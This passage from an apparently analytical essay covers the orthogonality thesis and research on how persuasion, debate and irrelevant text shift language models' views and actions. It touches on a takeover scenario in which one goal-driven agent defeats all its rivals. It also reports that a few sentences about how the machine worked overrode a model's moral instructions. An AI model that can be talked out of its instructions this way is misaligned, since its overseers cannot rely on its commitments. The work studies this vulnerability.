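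The essay takes more seriously the objection that a single agent might defeat all its rivals and then keep its goal forever. It answers that even this agent would have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it could not foresee. These needs give the agent good reason to stay intelligent but no reason to stop wanting paperclips.

One commenter on the essay pointed out that ants are enormously successful without much intelligence, and suggested that huge numbers of simple, quickly changing agents might outcompete very clever ones. The author replied that ants are not competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. Other critics objected that strong orthogonality concerns what a designer could build, so a prediction about which agents would survive competition doesn't contradict it.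 The prediction does challenge the training claim if "training" includes a long period of competition and self-modification. Even then it is not reassuring, because the author does not expect the winners to coexist peacefully with people.

### Could an argument change an entangled mind?

*No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* gives examples of minds that would resist even good arguments about facts. One believes that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. When someone points out that this method always fails, the mind takes its past failures as a reason to expect success. Entanglement can't help with a mind that rejects all evidence, but it might affect one that reasons well.

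In a Humean mind, an argument about facts can change what the mind wants as a means but not what it wants for its own sake. In an entangled mind, the same argument might also change a basic desire, because accepting a new belief could alter a state that encodes part of that desire. If a network has directions for truth and goodness, a shift that raises the reading on truth also raises the reading on goodness when the directions partly align, and lowers it when they are partly opposed. The effect on the desire therefore depends on how training shaped the network, not on whether the argument is sound.

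Several recent experiments have measured how arguments affect models' judgements and choices. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models debate moral dilemmas and questions about safety, or try to persuade each other over ten rounds. Before and after each conversation, the researchers asked a model for its view and had it choose an action that implied a view. The table shows how often the stated view and the chosen action changed.

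| Model | Stated view, after debate | Action, after debate | Stated view, after persuasion with facts | Action, after persuasion with facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 24.4% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 37.8% | 25.0% |

Conversation clearly affected both what the models said and what they chose, but the two did not always change together. Claude's actions changed more often than its stated views, while the reverse was true of the other models. Appeals to facts, values, empathy, social norms and respected figures did not detectably differ in their effects on GPT-5's and Claude's actions.

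In another experiment, Geng and colleagues had models read long political texts. Grok 4's views changed on 90% of a set of questions after it read conservative texts. When the researchers hid the sentences most relevant to each question, its views still changed 83% to 90% of the time. The general tone or framing of the texts seems to have influenced the model more than any particular argument about the question.

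Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked eight models to rate 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then gave them arguments for different ratings. The models moved 30% to 50% of the way towards the new rating when it was at most two points from their own, but only 7% to 24% of the way when it was at least four points away. Differences in how persuasive the arguments were did not explain this pattern. The models were also generally more influenced by a view when the prompt presented it as their own earlier answer.

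The pattern did not carry over to questions of fact, and one model, Qwen-3.7-Max, did not move towards false answers. This suggests that models respond differently to moral and factual disagreement, as one might expect if the two kinds of judgement were partly separate. However, rating a dilemma is still a judgement, and a model's rating could change without any change in its desires.

Persuasion can even affect work unrelated to the argument. In *Persuasion Propagation*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) argued with agents about controversial topics and then gave them unrelated tasks. In web research, the agents took 56% longer than a baseline and visited 16.3% more sites. But agents that changed their minds more easily did not reliably change their work more. An argument about online privacy, for example, gives an agent no reason to research diabetes differently, so these effects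 don't look like a rational response to new beliefs.

Text that contains no argument can also have a large effect. According to *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), adding emotional but irrelevant material to a prompt shifted models' moral judgements by 30% or more in some cases. In *HarvestBench*, four sentences about how the machine worked were enough to override the moral instructions. The researchers suggest that these sentences may have changed which persona controlled the model's behaviour.

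Training models to argue well, in the hope of making them more responsive to good arguments, could make them just as easy to sway with bad ones. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes an attempt in which a model wrote competing moral arguments from assigned points of view, such as utilitarianism, and then judged them itself in a tournament. The training made models more decisive but also easier to sway, perhaps because a model that rewards its own arguments may learn to prefer those that sound good.
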